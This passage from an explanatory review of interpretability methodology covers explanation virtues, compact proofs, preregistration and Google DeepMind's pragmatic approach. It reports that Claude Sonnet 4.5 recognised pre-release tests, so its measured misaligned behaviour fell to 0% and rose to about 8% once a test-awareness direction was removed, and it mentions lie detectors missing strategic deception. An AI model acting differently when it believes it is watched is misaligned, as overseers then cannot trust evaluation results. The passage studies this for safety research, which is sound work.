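where accuracy is the probability that E gives to the observed data. Suppose a description of a neuron as responding to days of the week has a log accuracy of −40 bits and a complexity of 30 bits, for a score of −70. Adding "except Thursdays in sports reports" raises the log accuracy to −37 but the complexity to 40, so the score falls to −77. The exception fits the data better but costs more than it gains.

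An explanation has another virtue, co-explanation, when it connects several observations. Suppose two units are each active on half of all inputs, and always on the same half. An explanation that treats the units as unrelated gives a probability of ½ × ½ = ¼ that both are active on a given input. An explanation with a common cause gives ½, even though the two explanations predict each unit on its own equally well.

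Ayonrinde and Jaburi find that current methods often don't account for simplicity, co-explanation, unification (how well an explanation can be expected to connect observations) and general laws of neural networks. They consider compact proofs promising, an approach that uses an explanation to prove a guarantee about a model's performance. A better explanation allows a shorter proof or a stronger guarantee.

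The definitions make disagreements more precise but do not always settle them. The complexity of a description depends on the language used to write it, and researchers can rarely calculate how probable an informal explanation makes their data. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts using the virtues to narrow down candidate explanations, but resolving a tie like the one between the two parallel paths still requires another experiment.

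### Exploration, usefulness and empty forms

Requiring controls and declared questions from the start could discourage researchers from exploring. Many useful hypotheses begin with a striking picture or an odd result that nobody planned to test. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work for this reason, and it also exempts studies of what people understand.

However, exploration and testing need different data. Someone who notices a pattern in 500 sentences and then tests it on the same 500 will find it again, whether or not it is real. In psychology, researchers often register a hypothesis and analysis plan before collecting the data for the test, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests doing the same in interpretability.

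*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, recommends that researchers set a time limit on exploration, then look for an objective task that can validate the insight, and move on if they can't find one. The team itself aims for a limit of two weeks. It also recommends trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting or reading the model's written reasoning.

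The team argues more broadly that usefulness may matter more than a complete account of a mechanism. Its main example is Claude Sonnet 4.5. When Anthropic tested this model before release, the measured rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%, because the model had become much better at recognising tests. Researchers subtracted a direction associated with that recognition from its activations, and the rate rose to about 8%. They did this with only a very incomplete understanding of how the model recognised tests. They derived the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better.

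The team also draws on its own work with SAEs in 2024, when it measured progress by how accurately and sparsely SAEs reconstructed activations. It later concluded that it had learned little from these measurements about what SAEs were good for. It learned more from specific tasks. For example, it had expected probes built on a few latents to work better on unfamiliar data, but this mostly turned out to be false. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the team's change of direction, Nanda (2025) likewise argues for objective tasks tied to concrete safety goals.

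This is a strong argument against judging every explanation by its completeness, but it doesn't remove the need for controls. The rise to 8% would mean little if any disruption to the model produced it, and the team calls ruling out such side effects a core difficulty. One check is to subtract random directions of the same length. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues more generally that a test of usefulness without a control or an estimate of uncertainty can also produce a spurious finding.

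The two sides partly agree, since the DeepMind team accepts a falsifiable prediction as a suitable task. But the team would judge an ambitious account of a whole mechanism by what it helps people do, while the statistical scheme would judge it by how well it answers the declared questions about the network. Success on a task may not carry over to new conditions. The team gives the example of a lie detector that responds only to open admissions such as "I should lie now". It would do well on a benchmark that contains such admissions but miss strategic deception. People can anticipate that failure only if they know what the detector responds to.

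Reporting rules can also produce papers that follow the form without giving any insight. Lin and Liu acknowledge that sections on assumptions could become boilerplate, and they want reviewers to distinguish a real test from a perfunctory list. An explanation can have low error and still give no insight, as the example of listing all the network's parameters showed. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore recommends choosing the permitted explanations with human limits in mind, since people can mentally simulate only a handful of interacting parts.

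Researchers have not yet agreed on one set of standards. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, describes the field's standards as still evolving and proposes another framework, with five dimensions of evaluation.
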